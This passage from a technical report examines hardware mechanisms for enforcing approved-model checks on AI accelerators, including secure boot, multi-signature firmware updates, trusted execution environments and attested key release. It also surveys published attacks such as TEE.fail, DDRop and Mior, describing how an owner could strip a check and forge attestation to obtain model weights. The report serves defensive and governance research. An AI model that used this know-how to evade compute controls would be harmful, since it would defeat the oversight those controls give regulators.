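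### Updates that need several signatures

A fixed verifier can require approval from more than one party. Caliptra's ROM already requires signatures from both the manufacturer and the owner. The owner therefore can't install firmware that lacks the check unless the manufacturer signs it, but the owner can also block a stricter version by refusing to sign it.

OpenTitan divides authority by boot stage instead. The Silicon Creator signs ROM_EXT, and the owner signs everything that runs after it. An execution check would have to be in ROM_EXT, since the owner could sign later code that omits it. But ROM_EXT finishes before the owner's code starts, and the check has to run each time a model loads, so the check would need a protected place to keep running.

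On today's accelerators, the vendor alone signs the firmware. For agreements between states, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes devices that accept new firmware or rules only with signatures from all the parties, or a large fraction of them. The verifier would have every party's public key and count the parties whose signatures are valid.

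If a device requires signatures from four of five parties, a thief would need to steal four keys to install a false update, and any two parties could block a genuine one. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder but would give each party a veto, even over an urgent security fix. Under ML-DSA-87, one of the algorithms Caliptra supports, five signatures take up only about 23 KB.

The fixed code has to do this counting. If the ROM accepted firmware with one company's signature and left the counting to that firmware, the company could sign a version that skipped it.

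Petrie and Aarne would allow different approvers for different types of update, and also updates that change the rules for approving later ones. The parties could then replace a stolen key or admit a new member. But they could also reduce the number of required signatures to one, so changing the approval rules should require at least as many signatures as any other update.

An owner can decline to install an update, however many signatures it carries. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a proposal for firmware that requires a licence, describes how the owner can then exploit a flaw indefinitely, even after a later release fixes it. If release 7 has a flaw that release 8 fixes, a chip whose counter has advanced to 8 refuses release 7, but a chip whose counter is still at 5 accepts it at any time.

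The proposal recommends testing thoroughly before each release and telling owners to update their firmware and advance the counter, but an unwilling owner can ignore that instruction. Regulators would have more leverage if licences expired, because they could refuse to renew the licence of a chip with old firmware. This would not work if the flaw also let the owner bypass the licence.

### Making secure boot permanent

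Hardware owners can often turn secure boot off. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose making it permanent on AI accelerators. They think a firmware update could probably remove the option to disable it. The chip would then run only approved system software, which could monitor every job.

Baker and colleagues have in mind agreements between states about clusters of thousands of chips. An appendix to their report outlines what the system software would do:

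1. The user declares whether a job is training or inference (running a finished model) and where in memory the weights and data will be.
2. The software analyses the job's code and data to test the declaration.
3. It checks that the model has the required properties, for instance certain results on safety evaluations.
4. The chip signs a certificate describing the job. To expose missing certificates, the chip could keep a count of them in secure storage, or inspectors could compare the computing time on the certificates with the cluster's total.

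Most of this is verification, but Baker and colleagues suggest adding enforcement through licences. A chip would slow itself down unless inspectors regularly confirmed from its certificates that it complied. In a more ambitious version, the chip itself would determine whether to run a job, which would make the scheme an execution check.

Permanent secure boot guarantees that the system software is present, but not that it can recognise a forbidden job. Baker and colleagues list recognising such jobs as an open research problem, because users may disguise their code, weights or data. A user could also connect approved chips to chips without the software, which could then exchange data unrecorded. One remedy Baker and colleagues propose is for each approved chip to require a certificate from every other chip in its cluster.

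A firmware update also can't make a chip more secure than the boot code beneath it. Baker and colleagues note that vendors have tried before to make secure boot impossible to disable and left exploitable flaws. They suggest instead a hardware counter that advances on every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. The owner could still disable secure boot, but an inspector would find out. The counter has to be large, because at 2 GHz a 32-bit counter would return to zero after about two seconds. A 64-bit counter would last about 290 years.

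This alternative works only where inspectors come to read the counter, so it suits a treaty better than a single private server.

### Flaws that no update can fix

Flaws in permanent boot code are also permanent. In 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch. With physical access and inexpensive equipment, owners could exploit it to run unsigned code before later protections started, and no software update could repair the consoles already sold. Baker and colleagues list NVIDIA, Apple and SpaceX as companies whose secure boot has failed, and add that Apple's boot ROM has also had unpatchable flaws.

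A similar flaw in an accelerator would let the owner of any affected chip bypass the execution check. An owner who controls the first code to run can replace the firmware, including the comparison logic and the key that verifies the allowlist.

Replacing the chips may be the only complete remedy for a flaw in boot ROM. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and calculate that replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a new security component inside the accelerator would displace older hardware in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work on it. A corrected boot ROM might take less time to design, but the old chips would still have to go out of use, and they would remain good enough to run a single altered model.

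Designers can leave themselves a way to repair the ROM code. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a version of OpenTitan for use inside larger chips that supports ROM patches stored in fuses. Anyone who can burn a valid patch into those fuses can change what the ROM code does, which weakens the guarantee and means the patches need as much protection as the ROM.

Avoiding the flaw is better, which is a strong reason to follow Anderson's requirement that a security mechanism be small enough to analyse completely. OpenTitan keeps its ROM as simple as possible, with minimal set-up and a signature check on the next stage. Caliptra's ROM does considerably more. Before loading any firmware, it can handle 17 kinds of command, including requests for random numbers and device certificates.

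The read-only memory also contains a procedure for opening finished chips to debugging tools. The chip issues its identifier and a random number, and the requester must return both with two valid signatures. An approval for one chip therefore does not open another. However, the debugging keys become part of the trusted computing base, and all this code, like the signature check, cannot be patched.

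An open design at least lets outsiders look for mistakes before a factory makes the masks. The security consultancy NCC Group (2023) assessed Caliptra for Microsoft in August and September 2023. Baker and colleagues also recommend formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. They consider it laborious and hard to apply to complex hardware or software, which is another reason to keep the ROM small.

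### Signature algorithms age

Even flawless boot code depends on its signature algorithm. If someone learns to forge signatures, every chip that relies on the algorithm alone will accept forged firmware. Revoking keys does not help, because the attacker can also forge signatures for the replacement keys.

This risk became more concrete on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The statement does not name the algorithms and describes the findings as no immediate threat to the public.

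The findings do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Unlike software, a boot ROM that recognises only a quantum-vulnerable algorithm cannot be updated to use another. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has told operators of national security systems to triage equipment they cannot patch. New purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

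The December findings also bear on a claim by Wang and colleagues that cryptographic enforcement would hold even against an AI of infinite intelligence, because its only option would be to try every possible key. The claim assumes that certain mathematical problems remain hard. That assumption looks less safe now that AI models have helped to find weaknesses in deployed cryptography, so a designer should hesitate to make a chip permanently dependent on a single assumption of this kind.

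Current designs require signatures from two different algorithms, so an attacker has to break both. OpenTitan's ROM requires one signature under ECDSA, which is based on elliptic curves, and another under ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard. A fuse setting can turn off the ML-DSA requirement, leaving only ECDSA. Caliptra pairs an elliptic-curve signature with one from either ML-DSA or LMS, another post-quantum algorithm.

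The newer algorithms need more space. In Caliptra, an ML-DSA signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for an elliptic-curve signature. New research can also weaken these algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, but does not affect any system in production. Otto reports separate research by Anthropic that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA without making a practical attack possible.

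LMS is a more conservative choice for boot code because it relies only on hash functions, which the check already needs for its digests. However, each key can sign only a limited number of times. Caliptra's LMS signatures include a 360-byte path through a hash tree, with 15 digests of 24 bytes each, so one key can produce 2^15, or 32,768, signatures. That is ample for firmware, and the key list has room for 32 such keys. The manufacturer must carefully record which leaves of the tree it has used, because signing two different releases with the same leaf could make forgery possible.

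A manufacturer can replace keys more easily than algorithms. In an older version of OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the public keys were in the ROM itself. The current design reads them from fuse slots marked blank, provisioned or revoked. If a key is stolen, the manufacturer can disable it in new chips without changing the ROM, but this does not protect chips made earlier. A new algorithm also needs new verification code. The fused key digest in an earlier CHIPS Alliance specification covered elliptic-curve and LMS keys but not ML-DSA keys, and ML-DSA support came with a new generation of the ROM.

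### Physical faults

A signature check can accept unsigned firmware even when its code and algorithm are sound. Petrie and Aarne warn that someone with physical access can cause this by disturbing a chip during start-up, a technique called fault injection. The attacker needs access to each chip, which makes the technique unattractive for a large cluster but practical for the owner of one server.

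Designers can add sensors that reset the chip when its voltage or clock behaves abnormally. They can also repeat the check, vary its timing at random, and encode the result so that one wrong bit cannot turn a refusal into an approval. Caliptra's function for checking ML-DSA signatures returns 32-bit patterns for success and failure that differ in every bit. OpenTitan's hardware initially allows only the ROM's code to execute, so a fault that merely sends the processor to the wrong address does not start unapproved firmware. These measures make an attack harder but can't rule it out, and some designs add an enclosure that responds to tampering.

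## How does a trusted execution environment protect a check while it runs?

Secure boot can ensure that an approved execution check starts, but it can't prevent the check from being altered afterward. Once the comparison logic is in ordinary memory, anyone who controls the host's operating system can overwrite it or change its result. A trusted execution environment (TEE) runs the check in memory that the rest of the machine can't access, and provides outsiders with signed evidence of which program is loaded there. For AI work, this protection must cover both the host's processor and the accelerator.

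### Confidential virtual machines

On servers, the usual TEE is a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hypervisor cannot read. AMD's technology for this is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's confidential mode for GPUs works only with such a virtual machine. An execution check would be a program inside the virtual machine, alongside the GPU's driver and the software that serves the model.

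The processor encrypts the virtual machine's private memory with a key that is unique to that virtual machine and never leaves the chip. Encryption does not stop the hypervisor from overwriting the memory, so SEV-SNP adds a table that records the owner of each 4 KB page. The processor consults this table and blocks the hypervisor from writing to the virtual machine's pages. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP over AMD's older SEV for this reason. TDX achieves a similar result with a small Intel-signed program that manages the virtual machine's private memory in place of the hypervisor.

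A TEE also disables debugging features such as breakpoints, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's white paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). An administrator could otherwise use those features to watch or alter the program from outside.

These measures keep out the host's administrator, but someone with administrator rights inside the virtual machine could still edit the check as easily as on any other computer. The virtual machine's image therefore has to be locked down as well. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes a design in which the model's provider builds the image, includes only the programs needed to serve the model, and disables remote login.

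### Measuring the launch

The host starts the virtual machine, so it could start one without the check. The hardware cannot prevent this, but it can make the substitution visible by measuring what the host loads. On AMD's processors, a built-in security processor computes a launch digest. It starts from zero and updates the digest for every page that the hypervisor loads before the virtual machine runs:

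D(n) = SHA-384 of [D(n−1), the digest of page n, the address and type of page n]

The final value is 48 bytes long. A changed page, a different address or a different order leads to a different value.

The hypervisor usually loads only a small start-up firmware this way, together with digests of the operating system's kernel and its start-up settings. The firmware rejects a kernel or settings that do not match these digests. The settings can include the root of a hash tree for the whole disk image, and Linux checks every read against it, as fs-verity does for a single file. If someone changes one byte of the comparison logic on the disk and the host keeps the old root, reading the changed data fails. If the host supplies the new root, the digest of the settings changes, and so does the launch digest.

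For attestation, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, to a program in the virtual machine. The program then requests a signed report from the security processor. The report contains the launch digest, the version of the security processor's firmware and 64 bytes that the program sets. The program puts the nonce in those bytes so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

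The same 64 bytes can hold a 32-byte nonce and the result of a check, such as the 32-byte root of a model's hash tree. The signature proves which virtual machine image produced the root. The verifier must still trust the software in that image to have hashed the same weights that it sent to the GPU, so the image needs review before anyone approves it.

TDX also offers registers that software can extend but not reset while the virtual machine runs. Each new value is a digest of the old value and the new entry. A check could add the root of every model it loads, and a user could not later erase an entry.

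Customers can sometimes use an existing verifier instead of writing their own. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a service that verifies a report and returns a token, which customers compare with their own policy to decide whether to trust the virtual machine.

### Extending trust to the GPU

A confidential virtual machine initially blocks all devices from its memory, including the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, sets up a protected connection. Together with NVIDIA's attestation software, the process works as follows:

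1. **Identity.** NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture. The verifier checks a chain of certificates to confirm that the GPU is genuine and that NVIDIA has not revoked its certificate.
2. **Secure session.** The driver and the GPU's firmware perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side sends a public value and both compute the same secret key. The host passes the messages along but cannot compute the key.
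3. **Signed measurements.** The verifier supplies a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report of its firmware and settings.
4. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA. It can do this inside the virtual machine or through NVIDIA's online service.
5. **Permission to start.** Software in the virtual machine puts the GPU into its "Ready" state, and the GPU begins to accept work.
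6. **Encrypted transfer.** The driver encrypts data for the GPU and places it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it into its own protected memory.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that CUDA programs may run only after successful attestation, but this depends on the software that sets the GPU's Ready state. A failed attestation keeps the GPU idle if the measured image sets Ready only after attestation succeeds and nobody can log in to override it. Users who control the image can write their own start-up code, which could set Ready without attestation.

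The encrypted transfer also protects data from alteration. The driver attaches a tag to each message, computed from the ciphertext and the session key. The GPU recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. Both sides count messages, so a repeated message fails. Blackwell GPUs can instead encrypt the link in hardware, which avoids the extra copy through the bounce buffer. The host's processor and any switch in between must also support this.

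Running the check in a trusted execution environment closes much of the gap between time of check and time of use. If the check hashes the weights in the virtual machine's protected memory and the driver sends that same copy, the host cannot swap the weights on the way. Confidential mode also blocks the host from changing them in GPU memory through the ordinary route over the bus. However, the GPU's memory is less protected than the virtual machine's. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) points out that H100 GPUs rely on access control and do not encrypt their memory while they run, which matters if the attacker has physical access.

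Confidential mode also interferes with other kinds of checks because it disables the GPU's performance counters, which could reveal what a customer is running. ShadowScope needs such counters to compare a kernel's behaviour with a recording. NVIDIA offers a development mode that keeps the encryption and re-enables the counters, but it is meant for tuning software and gives up some of the protection.

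### What NVIDIA's measurements cover

The reference values for an NVIDIA GPU come in two sets, one for the "driver" and one for the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card. The name "driver" is misleading. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports that attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver.

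According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but it does not measure the kernel driver itself, which runs on the host's processor. The developer concluded that the processor's own attestation would have to cover the driver.

These measurements also leave out GPU kernels and model weights. NVIDIA supplies the reference values, but it cannot know in advance which programs and models each customer will load. Attestation also typically happens once, at start-up, before the weights are loaded.

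A verifier has to combine several kinds of evidence to cover the whole job:

| Component | What reveals a change |
|---|---|
| GPU's start-up firmware, fuses and driver-loaded firmware | The GPU's signed report |
| Kernel driver, CUDA libraries and comparison logic | The virtual machine's measurements |
| GPU kernels or weights stored in the measured image | The virtual machine's measurements |
| Weights fetched later and GPU kernels compiled during the job | Only a check running inside the virtual machine |

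Intel recommends attesting the processor and the GPU together, since trust in the GPU depends on the TEE that manages its connection. An execution check needs both attestations, because a verifier who looked only at the GPU's report would accept a virtual machine that contained no check.

The components in the last row still need the methods for comparing weights and kernels described earlier. A TEE prevents changes to the comparison logic from outside, but it does not improve that logic. If the approved software lets unknown GPU kernels compile and run, as Red Hat's example configuration does, it will also do so inside a TEE.

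### Designs that do not trust the host

NVIDIA's approach leaves a large trusted computing base. It includes the processor's TEE and everything in the virtual machine that can affect the job, from the operating system to the CUDA libraries. That is far too much code to meet Anderson's requirement of complete analysis. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) explain in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* that a GPU needs this large base because the driver and other software on the host direct the GPU throughout a job, so the result is only as trustworthy as that software.

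Two other designs put the whole TEE in the accelerator, and the host merely passes along encrypted data. Vaswani and colleagues built one of them, called ITX, for an accelerator by the British company Graphcore. A compiler works out the entire job in advance, including every data transfer, and produces a program and a manifest with the program's digest. The job then starts in four steps:

1. A security controller on the board switches the accelerator into a trusted mode, which closes its memory and settings to the host, and erases the memory.
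2. The controller signs a report that covers the settings and the manifest. The owners of the model and the data check this report and send their decryption keys.
3. A small loader fetches the encrypted program in blocks of 1 KB, and circuits on the accelerator decrypt each block and check its tag.
4. The accelerator hashes the complete program. The controller compares the result with the manifest and stops the job if they differ.

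Step 4 is an execution check in hardware. The program contains the whole job, so a single digest covers all of it. The people running the job supply the reference value, so the check protects them from a dishonest host but would restrain them only if someone else had to approve the manifest. The prototype omitted this step; its loader did not measure the program after decryption.

Vaswani and colleagues tested ITX by training small image-recognition models. The largest took 3% longer to train with protection than without it (1,123 seconds instead of 1,089), and the smallest took 58% longer. Setting up and closing the TEE accounted for almost all of the extra time, and encryption during the job for only 4% of it. This fixed overhead would hardly matter in a training run that lasted weeks, but it would make ITX a poor choice for many short jobs. The prototype used one accelerator and did not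 encrypt the links between accelerators.

*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach with Huawei's Ascend 910A, but changed only firmware and software. The host sends an encrypted model and a list of tasks, such as a matrix multiplication or a memory copy. The accelerator closes its memory to the host before it decrypts anything. It then verifies the list and the compiled programs for each operation before running the model, so that the host cannot add a task that copies out the weights.

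Ascend-CC uses the accelerator itself to verify its equivalent of GPU kernels, whereas NVIDIA leaves this verification to software in the virtual machine. It also works with PyTorch and needs no special compiler. With Ascend-CC, a language model with 125 million parameters took 0.91% longer to run, and one with 8 billion parameters took 0.028% longer. The accelerator runs only firmware signed by its manufacturer, Huawei, so Huawei would have to adopt the design before anyone could use it on ordinary chips.

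NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of the company's confidential mode on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs running Qwen 3.5, an open-weight language model with 397 billion parameters. Throughput fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, depending on the length of the input and the number of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 configurations reached that level, and the average loss was about 3.9%. Most of the slowdown comes from submitting each piece of work securely, so work split into many small pieces slows down more than work submitted in a few large ones.

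The three sets of tests used different tasks and hardware, so their overheads show only a rough order of magnitude:

| Design | Trusted components besides the accelerator | What the attestation identifies | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITX | Security and control chips on the board, compiler | Settings and the manifest of the complete job | 3% to 58% more training time |
| Ascend-CC | None on the host | Firmware, task list and compiled operations | 0.028% to 0.91% more inference time |
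| NVIDIA confidential mode | Processor's TEE, operating system, driver and libraries in the virtual machine | GPU firmware and settings, plus the virtual machine through the processor's report | 1.0% to 7.5% less inference throughput |

NVIDIA's is the only one of the three that customers can buy as a supported product. A survey by elsiejang1 of the chips used by leading US AI companies found that NVIDIA's GPUs appear to be the only ones with confidential computing on the chip itself. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium lack it, and AMD's Instinct GPUs depend on extending the processor's TEE over the link. A rule requiring a TEE on the accelerator would currently exclude much of the hardware these companies use.

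Older GPUs could get some protection from *SAGE*, a system that Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023) built for NVIDIA's A100. The GPU needs no special security hardware, but the host's processor does, because the verifier runs in an Intel SGX enclave, a TEE that protects a single program. The verifier sends a random challenge to a small program on the GPU, which uses the challenge to compute a checksum of its own code. The program occupies all of the GPU's computing units and is designed to leave no time to spare, so an altered version should return a wrong checksum or take noticeably longer.

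If the answer is correct and arrives on time, the verifier and the GPU program agree on a secret key. The program then accepts only commands authenticated with that key. With this method, the GPU contains no permanent secret for an attacker to extract, but the verifier must know the GPU's exact model and clock speed. Ivanov and colleagues also assume that the machine's user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware. SAGE is meant to protect against remote attackers who can change any software on the host, and it does not address an owner who alters the hardware.

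### Support for several GPUs

Large models need more than one GPU, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its 2026 confidential-container design list multi-GPU support for the H100, H200 and B200. In August 2025, NVIDIA still described the B200 as limited to one GPU per virtual machine. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support multiple GPUs, but that statement relied on an earlier source and was out of date.

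The H100 and H200 use a mode called Protected PCIe, in which one virtual machine receives all eight GPUs in a server. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that this mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not traffic among the GPUs. To compensate, the verifier also examines the switches that connect the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* describes checks that confirm every GPU is in the right mode and the connections match the expected layout. Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the traffic among themselves.

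Eight GPUs are enough to run most models. Eight H100s with 80 GB each have 640 GB of memory, more than four times what the 140 GB model from the earlier examples needs. NVIDIA's performance test must have used several GPUs, because the model it tested takes up about 397 GB at one byte per parameter, more than any single GPU in the server can hold.

Ansari's concern still applies to the largest training runs, which use hundreds or thousands of accelerators. With NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers, a run on 10,000 GPUs would need at least 1,250 confidential virtual machines. Each would have to attest itself to the others, and the software would have to encrypt traffic between servers. Ansari rates TEEs as still needing research and development before regulators could rely on them, which remains reasonable for training at that scale. An execution check on a single server running a finished model doesn't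 need attestation or encryption between servers.

### Releasing a key only to an approved check

Attestation can enforce a rule if someone outside the machine holds something the user needs and releases it only after receiving an acceptable report. For example, if a model's weights are encrypted, the decryption key can be withheld until then.

NVIDIA published a reference architecture for this arrangement, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, and last updated it on 1 June 2026. It is for companies that want to run another company's secret model on their own servers. The company that operates the server must not get the weights, so the design already treats the machine's operator as someone to guard against. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and the accompanying pages describe the process:

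1. The model's provider builds and signs a virtual machine image and encrypts the weights. It stores the key in a key-management service, with a policy that specifies which measurements qualify for the key.
2. The server's operator turns on the GPU's confidential mode and starts the virtual machine from the provider's image.
3. A verifier sends a fresh nonce. A program in the virtual machine collects the reports from the processor and the GPU, along with the measurements of the image.
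4. The verifier compares this evidence with the approved values. If anything does not match, the service refuses to release the key.
5. If everything matches, the service sends the key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted session.

Suppose the provider's image includes an execution check that rejects unsigned adapters. An operator who wants to use one can copy the image, delete the check and start the altered version. But deleting the check changes the disk's hash-tree root, so the launch digest no longer matches the policy. The service then withholds the key, and the operator can't decrypt the 140 GB of ciphertext.

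The service withholds the key if certain components have changed, and NVIDIA lists the kernel, the drivers and the inference server among them. Even harmless changes have this effect, so the provider must approve new measurements after every security update before the service will release a key. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* also requires the system to "fail closed", meaning that it must withhold the key if the evidence or the reference values do not match the policy.

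This arrangement also provides rollback protection without fuses. If an approved image turns out to have a flaw, the provider removes its measurements from the policy, and the image cannot obtain the key the next time it starts. But a virtual machine that already has the key can keep running, because attestation normally happens only at start-up. The provider could limit this by using an image that shuts itself down after a set time, though that again requires a trustworthy clock.

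The key-management service needs as much protection as the check. In NVIDIA's example, the service is on the operator's premises. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* therefore treats the key administrator and the server administrator as separate parties, and warns that the design does not protect against a compromised key administrator. If the check is meant to restrain the server's owner, someone else has to control the service. The provider could control it, or a regulator could require its own approval for each key release.

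NVIDIA also excludes flaws in the inference software, side channels (indirect leaks, for example through timing) and physical attacks. A single successful attack defeats the scheme permanently, because whoever obtains the decrypted weights can run them on any machine without the check. Changing the policy afterwards does not revoke that access.

### Models that need no key

Attested key release cannot control weights that are already public. The same operator could download an open-weight model, fine-tune away its safeguards, switch the GPU to ordinary mode and run it. The operator would not need a key, so no key holder could require an attestation report before releasing one.

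The operator could even run the altered model in a confidential virtual machine. The processor would correctly measure the unapproved image, but the measurement would have no effect because nobody would check the report. A cloud provider would also find it harder to notice the model, since the TEE hides the virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor.

The forum author's certificate proposal is mainly about this kind of model. Key release works for a closed model that its developer wants to install on customers' servers. The developer already has a commercial reason to encrypt the weights in that case. If someone steals and publishes those weights, they become as hard to control as the weights of any open-weight model.

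A TEE can prove what ran inside it, but it does not force anyone to use it. On NVIDIA's GPUs, confidential mode is a setting that the server's operator turns on. An owner who leaves it off cannot produce valid reports, which matters only if someone else requires them. A cloud company could require them from customers who rent its GPUs, and a licensing scheme could make the chips slow down without them. If neither condition applies to a privately owned server, the accelerator itself would have to block ordinary work outside confidential mode.

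The same limit affects verification. Ansari suggests that a developer could use a TEE to prove to a regulator that it ran a particular safety evaluation, or that a training run did not use a prohibited dataset, without revealing the model. Such a proof covers only that job, not what the developer ran on other accelerators, or on the same ones before and after. To find undeclared work, an inspector would still need to compare the declared work with the cluster's total computing time, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

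## How well does that protection hold against someone who owns the machine?

The companies that make trusted execution environments do not promise to keep out an owner who opens the case. In October 2025, researchers disclosed that they had broken the protection of AMD's and Intel's server processors with equipment attached to the memory. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". NVIDIA also lists "side channels, or physical attack" among its exclusions. It says data-centre staff should not be able to see model weights or keys "through normal platform control", which does not cover someone who attaches equipment to the server.

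These terms suit a company that rents a server. It worries about a dishonest administrator or a network break-in, and it can leave physical security to the cloud provider. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that the recent physical attacks require someone to install a device on the machine, so guarded data centres resist them better.

When a rule is meant to restrict the owner, the guards work for the person it restricts. The owner can open the server at any time, with nobody else watching. The only one of NVIDIA's exclusions that is harmless here is availability, which NVIDIA does not promise because the operator can always switch the server off. Doing so would hurt a customer, but it wouldn't let the owner run a forbidden model.

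Some blockchain networks already use TEEs to restrain the owners of machines. Anyone can join such a network with a computer anywhere in the world if it passes attestation. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Poster*, a summary of their TEE.fail attack, that this use of TEEs goes beyond what the chip makers promise. The researchers broke the guarantees of several of these networks.

### Software, side-channel and physical threats

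*SoK*, which Wang, Huang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, surveys 51 designs for TEEs on accelerators. It groups attacks by whether they target the task (its code, data and model), the environment (the driver, control registers and hardware) or authenticity (whether the right model reaches a genuine device). It also separates software attacks from physical ones, and five of the 16 attack routes it lists are physical.

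The survey has no separate class for side channels, some of which need only software while others need equipment. They deserve their own class here because vendors treat them differently from ordinary flaws. *TDXRay*, AMD's response to one set of side channels published in 2026, calls them known, documented and out of scope.

For an execution check, authenticity matters most. The survey describes an attacker who gives the protected environment the wrong model or sends the work to an unexpected or emulated device, which is what an owner who wants to avoid a check would try to do.

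Wang, Huang and colleagues also found that 42 of the 51 designs rely on a TEE in the host's processor, as NVIDIA's does. A flaw in the processor can therefore undermine the accelerator's protection even if the accelerator has no flaw. Many of the designs lack memory encryption and cannot withstand physical attacks.

### Physical attacks on server processors

Four attacks published since autumn 2025 require a device attached to the server's memory and control of the host's software. An owner already controls the software and can buy or build the device.

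Battering RAM is the cheapest of these attacks. According to KU Leuven, whose researchers led the work, it uses a device that costs less than 50 euros and requires only limited physical access to the motherboard. It works on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel (2025) says the attack gives arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX, its TEE for single programs. The attack also affects AMD's SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers had broken AMD's protection a year earlier with $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD responded to that earlier attack with software fixes, which Battering RAM bypasses.

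WireTap exposed the keys that sign SGX attestation reports, so an attacker could forge a report. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of equipment for the two attacks at $50 to $1,000, with WireTap at the upper end. WireTap worked only on older Intel servers with DDR4 memory.

TEE.fail extended this result to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with fully trusted, up-to-date status. With such a key, they could sign a report for any program, including one running without protection. They also extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors.

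TEE.fail also affected GPU attestation. The researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and then ran work outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's check. They did not have to break the GPU, because a forged processor report let them claim that it belonged to a protected virtual machine.

The newest of the four attacks is DDRop, which De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed in September (*DDRop*, 2026). The parts cost $159 when bought for ten devices, not counting labour. Someone can install the device in minutes during a single visit, and everything after that happens in software. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones could only read its data.

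DDRop lets the owner start a virtual machine and replace its launch measurement with that of an approved one. Intel's processor then signs a valid report containing the false measurement. TDX's optional stricter mode prevents tampering with other people's virtual machines, but it does not stop owners from forging the measurement of their own. A customer who relied on such a report could entrust data to a virtual machine with a back door, and a regulator could accept a virtual machine that lacks an execution check.

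Under key release, a service withholds a model's decryption key until it receives an acceptable report. This fails against such an owner, who can copy the approved image, remove the execution check, start the altered copy and forge its measurement. The GPU's report correctly shows that its firmware and settings are in order, but it does not cover the virtual machine. The service then sends the key, and no later fix can take it back.

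Software updates cannot repair this weakness, so fixing it requires new processors. Server processors encrypt up to 1 TB of memory, compared with 512 MB on earlier desktop chips, and their designers gave up some of the earlier chips' guarantees to make this practical. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change the memory encryption of current processors through an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

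### Attacks that need no tools

An owner may not have to open the case to defeat the protection. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack on SEV-SNP that worked every time without physical access. It gave a malicious host full access to protected memory and the ability to forge attestation reports.

In November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published Mior, another attack with the same consequences but unrelated to the flaw behind Fabricked. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), it requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the host's start-up firmware), plus a plug-in device such as a graphics card. Every AI server has such a card. In one test on a current AMD processor, the attack opened a protected virtual machine in all 1,000 attempts. *Mior* (2026), the researchers' page, calls the attack software-only.

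AMD's threat model assumes a hostile BIOS, so Mior defeats a protection that AMD promised. AMD has prepared new firmware and plans to deliver the complete fix to server makers in December 2026.

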